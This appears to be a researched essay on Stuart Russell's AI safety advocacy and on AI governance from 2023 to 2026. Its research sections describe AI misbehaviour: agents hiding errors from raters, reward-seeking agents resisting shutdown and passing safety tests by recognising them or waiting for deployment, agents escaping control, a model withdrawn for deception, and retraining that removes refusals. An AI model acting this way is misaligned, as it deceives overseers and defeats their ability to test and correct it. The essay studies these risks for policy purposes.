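Liability is easier to introduce than proof of safety because the regulator wouldn't need to understand the technology as well as the company does. But it works badly for the dangers that worry Russell most. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, even if it causes $1 trillion of damage.

Russell's own example is also better evidence for independent inspection than for liability. Boeing rushed its 737 Max into service, two crashes killed 346 people, and the affair cost about $80 billion. Russell blamed deregulation and said Boeing had bypassed certification. The American regulator had in fact certified the plane, although it left much of the checking to Boeing. Boeing knew it would have to pay for a crash, but that did not prevent the mistake.

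### The second conference

On 20 February 2026 Russell spoke for IASEAI at an event for policymakers in New Delhi, held alongside that year's government summit, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Four days later he was in Paris for the association's second conference, at the headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended.

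Russell asked the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was trying to build AGI and had set up safety tests, and that the systems began to fail them all and behave dangerously. He meant that this had already happened. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that his examples included AI agents escaping human control or plotting to escape. He thought such results should make policymakers act.

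A failed test is weaker evidence than an accident, because researchers often design tests to tempt a system into misbehaving. Such a test can show that a system is able to deceive people, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Russell's complaint still holds, because nobody had decided in advance what should happen after a failure. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS scientists had proposed tripwires, which are test results that trigger a response agreed beforehand. Without them, a company can explain away each bad result.

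Some participants proposed independent bodies to oversee and verify AI systems, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, a summary of an article about the conference. The summary also reports that the United States sent no "meaningful delegation", which must refer to officials, since many American experts take part in IASEAI. According to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, Nathan Walker and Marc Rotenberg were among the speakers at a session on human values and social norms, where Walker presented an index of AI and human rights. Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose guidelines had given Russell the idea of compulsory shutdown.

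The absence of officials matters because most of the leading AI companies are American. Russell found allies in both parties when he testified in 2023. At the January webinar, he said that this agreement lasted until the 2024 election, and that venture capitalists then persuaded Donald Trump and, through him, the Republican party to oppose regulation. Even if he is right about the cause, an association whose president describes one party's policy as the work of investors will find it harder to win that party back.

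### Safety and ethics in one name

"Safe" and "ethical" stand for two groups of researchers who had often been at odds. AI safety researchers mostly study extreme risks from future systems, above all loss of control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study the harm existing systems do to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

The disagreement was public at the Bletchley summit, which prompted IASEAI's founding. Civil society groups at the summit, joined by the AI Now Institute, issued a statement asking governments to regulate harms that were already well established. They pointed to systems that influence workers' pay, decide who receives benefits or use biometrics to identify migrants.

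The disagreement over AI's present and future harms was sometimes personal too. Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020 and then Margaret Mitchell, who had led its work on AI ethics. When Hinton left the company in 2023 and warned about future AI, Mitchell told Fortune that she was upset he hadn't spoken up while he had power there. She said he was "skipping over" the harms AI was already doing "to worry about something farther off". Hinton and Mitchell both gave keynotes at Russell's conference less than two years later.

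There is a good theoretical reason to put them on the same programme. If a company trains a hiring model to pick people who resemble its past employees, and it has mostly employed men, the model will reject qualified women. This is an example of the King Midas problem that doesn't require AGI.

Ethics researchers can also teach safety researchers something, because they have thought harder about whose objectives a machine should serve. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group would repay a loan but only 40 in the second. A bank with a perfect predictor would approve 60 and 40, so the groups would have unequal chances of a loan. If the bank must approve 50 from each group, it refuses ten people who would have repaid and lends to ten who will default. Better technology can't remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose between equal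 approval rates and lending only to those who will repay.

Speakers at the first conference disagreed about how to measure bias, and some thought people would have to accept it. Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon University proposed ranking several measures of fairness by drawing on John Rawls, the philosopher who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society.

Evi Micha raised a related problem in the training of chatbots. Companies commonly use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model to turn people's comparisons of answers into a score for each answer. The model assumes that the bigger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Micha showed that this method violates basic principles of fair voting, such as the principle that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score. This finding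 bears directly on how one machine should serve many people who disagree, a problem Russell had left open in his own theory.

The two groups still disagree about what AI is. Hinton used his keynote to argue that language models understand language much as people do, by adjusting the meaning of each word to fit the words around it. He also argued that machines will overtake people because they can share what they learn much faster, a conclusion he called "very scary". Mitchell had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", which argued that such models put words together without any grasp of their meaning. Loss of control is a serious prospect if Hinton is right, but if "Stochastic Parrots" is right, people are more likely to be harmed by trusting text that a model produced without understanding it.

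Even so, they found some common ground on policy. Forrester counted Hinton, Mitchell, Dragan and Bengio among those who shared a sense of urgency, and reported an "overwhelming consensus" that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it. People could agree with that whether they thought AGI was dangerous or just a foolish goal that wastes money. In a *Guardian* column, *I Met the 'Godfathers of AI' in Paris*, Hurst (2025) still found the experts split between those worried about future threats and those worried about present dangers, with "dire warnings" from both camps.

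The ethics side has broadened the right to know. IASEAI's working group on transparency, chaired by CDAC Network's director, Helen McElhinney, is concerned with people's right to know when AI shapes decisions about them, as well as when they are talking to a machine. Russell's original rule wouldn't help a refugee if an algorithm denied her aid and an aid worker told her the decision, because she would be talking to a person.

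Mitchell and her Hugging Face colleague Sasha Luccioni sit on the association's Community Committee, along with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, which Russell's 2023 proposals would have come close to banning. None of the five priorities mentions such models, but a rule that developers must prove their systems safe before release would severely restrict them. The association's two halves might disagree if a government asked it to draft that rule.

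### Influence

IASEAI grew quickly but is still small. O'Donovan and colleagues invited about 50 times as many AI researchers to their 2024 survey as the association has members, and many of its members are not researchers. But its total of 136 affiliates compares well with the 126 partners that the Partnership on AI reported in 2024, eight years after it was founded.

Two professional societies, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery, were bringing technical and ethical experts together before IASEAI was founded. They have run a conference on AI and ethics for years. Computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers organise it together, according to the *Proceedings of the Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026). IASEAI differs mainly in wanting to change the law.

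IASEAI has not yet shown that it has influenced governments. CDAC Network, which has every reason to praise it, credits it with a growing membership and a successful conference, but not with influencing a government decision. Bengio and Ressa, two of the conference's first keynote speakers, now co-chair a United Nations scientific panel on AI. They presented the panel's preliminary report before governments met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel gives them an official audience that IASEAI lacks, but both were famous long before they spoke at its conference.

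The association is seeking liaison status with ISO, the international standards organisation, and accreditation with the UN and UNESCO. This work is dull, but it may be the association's most promising route to influence. A liaison body can comment on draft standards and send experts to meetings, though it can't vote. Companies already send many experts to such meetings, where a single definition can determine how much a law requires, so a few well-prepared volunteers could make a difference.

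IASEAI also depends heavily on Russell. He chaired the committee that planned it, its interim director comes from his research centre, and three of its five policy priorities repeat his requests to the Senate. Both conferences took place at organisations he was already advising in 2023. New associations often begin this way, and the director's interim title suggests that someone else is meant to take over. But until there is a successor, a government can treat IASEAI's view as Russell's own, endorsed by more people.

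The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, attended the first conference. Its *IASEAI '25* (2025) objected that the conference had mainly gathered people "already committed to AI safety". The center wanted the discussion to include sceptics of regulation, among them people who worry about growth or national security. The invitations made this problem worse, because people who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to submit a statement of interest. Trade associations don't invite their opponents either, so this does no great harm to a lobbying organisation, but it weakens the claim that a consensus at the conference represents what experts think.

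Forrester, which advises businesses on technology, noticed that hardly anyone from the ordinary companies that buy AI came to the first conference, although officials, academics and people from the leading AI developers did. Forrester thought these customers had the most leverage. A bank or an airline can refuse to sign a contract until the seller accepts liability, without waiting for Congress.

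## Scientific papers for policymakers and the research that continued, 2023 to 2026

Russell told the Senate in July 2023 that he was "primarily an AI researcher", and his publications mostly support the description. Since 2022 he has continued to publish technical papers, but has also co-written articles arguing for particular laws and contributed to documents recording what large groups of experts agree on.

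### Technical papers

Some of this research tested claims he had made to politicians. He had suggested to the senators that language models had trouble making plans because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. In 2024 Erik Jenner, Russell and colleagues examined the neural network inside Leela, a strong chess program, as it chose a move in a single pass without searching through possible continuations. In positions with one clearly best line, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy from the network's internal activity. The result weakens the reason Russell had given, although two turns is a short plan and Leela is not a language model.

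The same year, Leon Lang, Russell and colleagues studied training in which people rate an AI's work but see only part of it. Suppose an AI agent tries to install a program and the rater reads only the log. If the installation fails, an agent that hides the error message gets a better rating than one that shows it, so the training rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues proved conditions under which training on ratings must produce this kind of deception or a wasteful effort to impress the rater.

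Russell also co-authored *AssistanceZero*, which applied assistance games to Minecraft, and Garber and colleagues' objection to his own off-switch theorem. These papers show that his group remained productive, but they are weaker evidence of how he spent his time, because doctoral students do most of the daily work in a university laboratory.

### A plan for governments

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, set out a fuller programme for governments than the pause letter had. They released it in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Russell is 22nd in a list of 25 authors, which also includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the other three conveners of the dialogues with Chinese scientists. They made these demands:

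- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By the estimates they cite, only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety.
- Governments should register the most advanced models, monitor the use of supercomputers, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.
- Outside auditors should have access from the start of a model's development, including to its inner workings, and be able to retrain it.
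- Developers should submit a safety case showing that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. They should be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.
- For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that can withstand another state's hackers.
- Until such laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, saying what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

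The auditors need to retrain a model because it may be able to explain how to make a virus more dangerous but refuse to do so. A little extra training can remove the refusal and reveal what an attacker could get out of the model.

Under the plan, strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. Russell and Andrew Ng disagreed about how soon dangerous systems might arrive, but Ng could accept a rule that would not apply for 30 years if he was right. However, somebody has to notice when AI reaches the threshold. Bengio and colleagues concede that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. They therefore want large safety margins, which would bring some harmless models under the strict rules and give Ng a reason to object again.

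### Agents that tests cannot clear

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* on 5 April 2024, concerns "long-term planning agents", systems that choose their actions to achieve results far in the future. Michael Cohen, a research fellow at CHAI, wrote it with Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell.

An agent trained to maximise a reward may get more of it by taking control of whatever supplies the reward than by doing what people want. Like Russell's coffee robot, it has a reason to keep people from stopping it, which it could do by hiding its intentions and behaving well in safety tests.

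Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are dangerous but misbehave only when they don't recognise that they are being tested. If they never recognise the test, all 100 fail and only the 900 safe agents pass. If they recognise it 90 per cent of the time, 90 of them pass too. About 9 per cent of the agents that passed are then dangerous, compared with 10 per cent before the test.

Testers can try to make their tests look more like ordinary use, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that an agent need not recognise a test to pass it. The agent could behave harmlessly until a date by which it expects to be in use.

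Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, should strictly control the resources needed to build them, and should make reporting mandatory. This approach is stricter than the safety cases in the other *Science* article, because no amount of good test results would exempt a developer.

Their argument about what a test can show is strong for an agent that is already scheming, but it does not establish how many agents would scheme. If only one in 10,000 were dangerous, a useless test would matter much less. A regulator would also have to decide which agents were "sufficiently capable" without relying on their test results. The obvious substitute is the amount of resources used to build an agent, much like the computing limit FLI suggested for the pause.

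### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what safety researchers should work on. Russell helped plan the meeting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio, and on research plans by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government bodies. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use.

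The Singapore meeting included researchers from AI developers, who had been almost absent from the dialogues with Chinese scientists, and gave governments a list of research to fund. The list was easier to agree on than a licensing law because nobody had to give anything up. But the drafters tried to include topics suggested by academia, industry and civil society, so a topic's inclusion is weak evidence that most participants thought it urgent, and funders with limited money would still have to choose among the topics.

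*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's IT ministry and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because some of them advise governments, it has a more direct route into policy than an article in *Science*.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If tests cannot establish that a capable agent is safe, a developer needs other evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors included Russell, Bengio and Tegmark, proposed mathematical guarantees. The paper set out a research programme and argued that developers should have to prove that dangerous systems are safe.

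They began with the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they wrote, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This estimate is slightly generous, because a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. It also stops being valid if conditions change, for instance if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade by developing better theory.

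A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself. The table shows them for two of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples.

| Component | What it is | Translating a program into another language | Driving a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of what the AI's actions would cause | The inputs the program may receive, and what an attacker can do | Roads, weather, other vehicles and people |
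| Safety specification | A precise statement of which results are acceptable | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security holes | Driving rules, ranked by importance |
| Verifier | A procedure that checks the AI against the specification, using the world model | A proof that covers every permitted input | A limit on the probability of breaking a rule |

In one version, the AI proposes an action and the verifier allows it only if it meets the specification. The verifier can check the proposal without information about how the network produced it, which appeals to anyone who shares Russell's worry that nobody understands large neural networks.

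The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this minimum is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A system that takes one step a minute would need an ε of about one in 50 trillion to guarantee that the risk of human extinction stays within Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. This is a worst case, since most errors in a model would not kill anyone.

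Writing the specification brings back part of the King Midas problem. A specification only has to list what must not happen, so it can be much shorter than a complete list of human wishes. But a machine pursuing some other goal within those limits can still push whatever the specification leaves out to an extreme. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that measurable substitutes for "harm" can fail in this way. They list assistance games, with a proof that the machine benefits the person, as one possible source of specifications. They also note that a person's behaviour often fits many different sets of preferences.

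### What a proof is about

The most detailed criticism was Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that mathematicians can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on a Mars mission.

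Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to prove that a DNA synthesis machine would not produce anything dangerous. Dickson replied that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. By comparison, researchers in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, added in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework shifts the problem rather than solving it, because a developer has to show that the world model is accurate instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also thinks verifying the neural network itself is hopeless, because even a small model has billions of parameters.

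One of the framework's co-authors answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a world model can leave things uncertain and still be reliable, as long as the real outcome always falls within the range it allows. For example, to show that a machine will not overheat, an engineer needs to know that its temperature will stay below 50 degrees, but not the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a biologist could check whether any of its proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell, and would not need to simulate a body. This cautious check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

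That is a good answer to Dickson's demand for a whole-body simulation, but it narrows the guarantee, because the check would pass a virus that kills wheat. A reader of Dickson's essay pointed out that the researchers who proposed the framework had suggested machines that cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could build such machines much sooner, but the machines would not stop a new virus.

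The same reply concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open-ended as ordinary language. It suits power grids, supply chains and software much better. Russell had asked the Senate in December 2023 to require proof that AI systems would not defame real people, but one of his co-authors now doubted that anyone could supply such proof for chatbots.

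### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that AI would soon do most of the laborious work of proving things. He wrote that experts expected it to reach the level of someone with a doctorate by 2026. The experts were right, and if anything too cautious. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He thought the hard part was writing the world model and the specification, and faster proofs do not show whether those are correct.

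The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. David Dalrymple started it and Nora Ammann later took over; both co-wrote the 2024 paper. They originally hoped to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments that powerful systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks their output.

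In November 2025 Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the programme was changing course. It had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI to write models and proofs, but the leading companies' general models were improving so fast that he expected them to be able to do much of this anyway. He cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The £18 million went instead into open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software together with proofs that it works.

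The political half of the plan did less well. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. The programme now concentrates on protecting software and critical infrastructure from attack. One early idea was a firewall, with a proof that it works, for power grids and water systems that send data over the internet.

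This work is useful because verified software would leave hackers fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. But the programme now aims mainly to protect society from dangerous AI, whereas Russell had wanted to stop companies from releasing it. Ammann also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, which would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. Companies increasingly sell this kind of long-term planning, so a ban on the most capable planning agents would cost them far more than it would have in 2024.

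Other researchers continue to work on the part Dickson thought was hardest. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn and continually revise a model of their surroundings, in a form that engineers can check. It cites work measuring how far such a model departs from reality, but it is mainly a plan for future research.

### Regretting the word "alignment"

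In late September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview reported in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua, he also said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014 because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable. He rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run on its own.

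This fits his theory well, though the headline makes it sound like a retreat. His off-switch theorem depends on the machine remaining uncertain about what people want, so Russell would have reason to fear a machine that was certain it was perfectly aligned.

Russell is partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because a reader could easily take two of his statements as a demand for perfection. His 2016 paper on assistance games begins with the claim that a helpful machine needs to align its values with people's, and the first of his three principles is that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.

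His remarks also complicate certification, which he called for again in the interview. If alignment is never complete, a regulator has to decide how much is enough and check again whenever a developer changes the system. Aviation regulators similarly require airlines to keep inspecting and repairing an aircraft after it is certified.

The OpenAI case is some evidence against the stronger claims about testing, because the tests found deception and the company acted on the result. Cohen and colleagues could answer that they were writing about more capable agents, and that catching one deceptive model shows nothing about the models that passed.

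### Does advocacy cost a scientist credibility?

In an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists who campaign for laws lose the trust that makes people listen to them. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. People rated the scientist about equally credible in five versions, including one in which he wanted to limit carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

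The result suggests that people object more to some policies than to advocacy itself. Russell's call for companies to show that their products are safe is probably easier to accept than his plan for chips that run only approved software. But each version had only about 200 readers, so Kotcher and colleagues could have missed a small loss of trust. They also tested a single post by a stranger, whereas Russell has campaigned for years.

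Party politics seems to be more dangerous. For an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang recruited more than 4,000 Americans and told some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and asked for its articles on vaccines less often. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

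Russell mostly argues for laws, which is different from endorsing a candidate, so this advocacy resembles Kotcher's experiment more than Zhang's. His remark in January 2026 that investors had turned the Republican party against regulation is closer to Zhang's. Both experiments measured public opinion, but Russell also depends on what other AI researchers think of him, because a legislator who doubts him is likely to ask one of them whether he is right.

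## 2025 and 2026: calls for binding limits, and what governments did

In the pause letter of March 2023, Russell and the other signatories asked AI companies to stop for six months, and wanted governments to step in only if the companies would not. By autumn 2025, he was asking governments for binding limits on every developer, with no fixed end date. Between September 2025 and March 2026, he backed four public appeals and made a fifth in an interview in New Delhi.

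### From red lines to a prohibition

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that no AI system or user may cross, and to enforce them. Maria Ressa, who had given a keynote at IASEAI's first conference, announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Russell signed it, and according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), his research centre CHAI organised the campaign with two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had joined by the launch.

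The list of signatories later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed, but their companies did not. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, also signed. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines in 2024.

The organisers gave examples of red lines, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or pretend to be human, but endorsed none of them. This made the call easy to sign but less useful to a diplomat than the five red lines the IDAIS scientists had written. In the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the signatories asked for a "political" agreement, which heads of government could make in a joint statement without a treaty. This was realistic with 15 months left, but a joint statement was unlikely to provide the strong enforcement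 they also wanted.

The signatories cited the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. UN members failed to agree on a treaty on human cloning and adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005 instead. Both precedents show that rival states can condemn the same thing, but the signatories also wanted binding limits that would be enforced, which are harder to achieve.

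A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Russell, who signed the statement, wrote, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," in a comment printed by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He argued that it was reasonable to demand proper safeguards first because the developers themselves see a real chance that the technology will wipe out humanity. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

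Russell's description fits only the first condition, scientific agreement on safety, which is the burden of proof he had put to the Senate in 2023. Under the second, public buy-in, the prohibition would continue until the public wanted superintelligence, even if researchers proved they could build it safely. That makes the second condition a rule about who decides rather than a safety measure. There is a good case for such a rule, because a safe machine could still put most people out of work. But the signatories did not say who would declare that scientists agreed or how to measure public buy-in, and a legislator would need answers to both. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, and by February 2026 its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was citing 130,000.

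That month Russell was in New Delhi for the fourth government summit on AI. He had taken part in an official preparatory meeting there in November (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". According to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026), he believed that the heads of the leading AI companies all wanted to disarm but could not alone, because investors would fire them. He added that some had said so publicly and others had told him privately.

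Nobody can check the private conversations, and an executive has little to lose by telling a worried professor that he would stop if he could. But if the claim is true, it supports FLI's 2023 argument for a joint pause, because a common rule would let the companies do what they already wanted without falling behind competitors.

Russell also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles that unions, churches and campaign groups had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. FLI announced it on 4 March 2026. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) lists him as an endorser but not as a drafter. The unusually broad coalition included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

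Several of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeat what Russell had asked the Senate for: an off switch, labels on machine-made content, and no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. Others are tougher. If it was not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, it would need an independent review before anyone developed it. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. The declaration also repeats the prohibition on superintelligence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement about workers.

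On 27 March Russell signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures founded by Nelson Mandela. The Elders called on governments to manage AI urgently and rejected the claim that technology moves too quickly to regulate. But the declaration's three priorities are military use, human rights and the environmental harm from data centres. It includes no prohibition and does not mention loss of control by name. Russell signed as president of IASEAI, and the text suits an association that has to keep safety and ethics researchers together.

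His demands had therefore hardened less steadily than the superintelligence statement suggests, since he signed both mild and severe texts within the same month. The severe texts were also consistent with his earlier position, because the burden of proof he had demanded since 2023 already amounted to a prohibition on anything nobody could show to be safe. By 2025 he was willing to sign a text that used the word "prohibition".

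### Expert witness for Elon Musk

Russell also made his argument in court, testifying in Oakland, California, on 4 May 2026 as an expert for Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, had sued the company and Sam Altman for abandoning its charitable mission. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, reported that Russell's fee was $5,000 an hour. The dangers he listed included discrimination, lost jobs and chatbot users spiralling into psychosis. He also argued that the first company to develop AGI would gain an increasing lead over the rest, and that this winner-take-all contest was itself a threat to humanity.

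The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." That limited what Russell's evidence could do. He described a tension between pursuing AGI and keeping it safe, but eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that such a tension does not show that OpenAI broke a particular promise. On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether he was right.

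The appearance carried some risk for Russell. In 2023 he had questioned the motives of sceptics with a financial interest in AI, and now he was taking money from the owner of a rival AI company, whom the judge had described as working "in the exact same space". He had been giving the same warnings without a fee for more than a decade, so the money is a poor explanation of his views, but opponents can cite it if he questions their financial motives again.

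### The 2023 proposals, three years later

The table shows where the main things Russell asked the Senate for stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Proposal | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | None | No licence, but makers of high-risk products must assess them before sale | No licence by that name, but public chatbots need clearance before launch |
| Registration | President Trump revoked a reporting rule for the largest training runs in 2025 | Makers must notify the Commission of the most powerful models | Companies file their public services and algorithms with the internet regulator |
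| Telling people they are talking to a machine | Some state laws | Required since August 2026 | Labels on machine-made content required since September 2025 |
| Removal from the market | No special federal power over AI | Authorities can order it | The regulator can suspend a service |
| Termination of every copy | None; California's governor vetoed a shutdown duty | A stop button for high-risk systems, but no duty to reach every copy | No general duty |
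| An agency | A centre for voluntary testing, and a task force | The AI Office, set up in 2024 | The existing internet regulator |
| An international body | Opposed | Supports UN talks | Proposed its own organisation in 2025 |
| Research funding | No programme on the scale he wanted | General research grants, and a pilot institute for AI in science | State laboratories, with no published total |

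None of the three has adopted the whole programme. The EU's laws come closest to it, while China comes closest to licensing in practice, though its reasons differ from Russell's.

### California and Congress

The strongest American attempt was a California bill, SB 1047, written by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down every copy under their control. The state could have sued if a model caused a catastrophe. In August 2024 Russell, Bengio, Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support. They called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and repeated the point that sandwich shops are more tightly regulated than AI.

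Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size rather than by use, so it would cover a large model used for harmless tasks but not a small one that ran a power grid. His complaint about the threshold is reasonable, but it supports covering the small model too, and the veto left both uncovered.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It dropped the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and undergo audits. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, which encourages companies to write plans that are easy to keep. But because the plans must be public, outsiders can use them to catch companies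 breaking their promises, which they could not do in 2023.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who hosted Russell at the July 2023 hearing, tried to act on what they heard. Within two months they had announced a plan for an independent body that would license advanced AI. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Developers who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The fine would make the testing enforceable, unlike voluntary testing, but Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026.

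The dispute in Washington has been partly about whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. If those challenges succeed before Congress passes its own law, Americans will have less AI regulation than when Russell signed the red-lines call.

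### The EU's timetable

The bans in the EU's AI Act applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can fine a maker up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue and require it to restrict or recall a model. The power to order a recall is very close to the removal from the market that Russell had described to the senators, except that he wanted certain kinds of misbehaviour to trigger removal automatically, while the Commission can choose whether to order it.

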